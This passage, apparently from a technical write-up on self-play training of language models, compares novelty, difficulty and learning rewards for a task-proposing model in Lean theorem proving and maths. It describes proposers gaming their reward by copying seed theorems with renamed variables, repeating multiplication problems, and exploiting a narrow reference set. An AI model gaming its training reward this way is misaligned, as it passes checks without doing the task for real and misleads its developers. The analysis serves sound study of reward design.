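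This measure underestimates copying when the proposer renames variables. If the seed is a + b = b + a and the proposer writes x + y = y + x, the two theorems share only the plus and equals signs, two of their six distinct symbols, so the copy would keep two-thirds of its reward. Renaming is less effective in longer theorems because they contain more words that it doesn't change. At iteration 40, only 1.0% of theorems were pure renamings. The later figures count shared symbols, though, so if the proposer learned to rename more thoroughly, they might not show it.

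With the novelty factor, the solver had proved 2,031 theorems by iteration 150, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward. It passed 2,010 after 93 iterations, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. The saving reflects the same small lead, because progress is slow late in training and 21 extra theorems correspond to many iterations. Each method was run only once, so it is unclear whether the lead would happen again.

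Between iterations 15 and 115, the version that mostly copied its seeds was ahead of the version with the difficulty reward by an average of 3.1 theorems, while the version with the novelty factor was ahead by 13.6. A proposer that wrote little new mathematics therefore did about as well as one with a standard difficulty reward. The solver also attempts every unproved target theorem in each iteration, and most of its progress probably came from those attempts.

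### The reference problems decide what counts as improvement

A learning reward depends on how well the solver later does on other problems, whereas 1 − s depends on how well it does now on the proposed task. With a learning reward, the solver's right answers no longer lower the proposer's reward, except that *CompassPlay* still excludes tasks the solver always gets right.

This removes the incentive behind the "tunnel-vision" proposer, which could earn full reward forever by setting multiplication problems of the right length. A perfect learning reward would fall to zero once longer multiplications stopped helping with the reference problems, even if the solver still got only 26% of the multiplications right. A test that passes at random would also earn nothing on average, because the solver learns nothing from practising on it.

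SOAR can still reward repetition in a narrow case, however. If a proposer's questions raise accuracy by an average of 0.009, they never reach the 0.01 needed to replace the solver. The solver then restarts from the same point every round, and the same questions can earn the same reward again. Raising the threshold would make this repetition easier, while lowering it would let more copies replace the solver after scoring higher only by chance.

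The larger risk is a poor choice of reference problems. With 32 maths problems as the reference, the proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether its tasks improve or harm the solver's other skills. The Lean experiment is an extreme case. The reference for each new theorem was a single proof the solver already had, so copying earned a high reward.

A broad reference that the proposer can't see makes this kind of shortcut harder. Sundaram and colleagues drew the 64 hard problems for each round from a larger set and tested on separate ones. They also tested on OlympiadBench, which played no part in the reward. Training on questions from the two SOAR experiments raised scores there by 6 and 3 points, so the gains extended beyond the reference. But one of the two sets did no better on OlympiadBench than questions from proposers trained with a difficulty reward, which suggests that the learning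 reward's advantage is greatest on problems like those in its reference.
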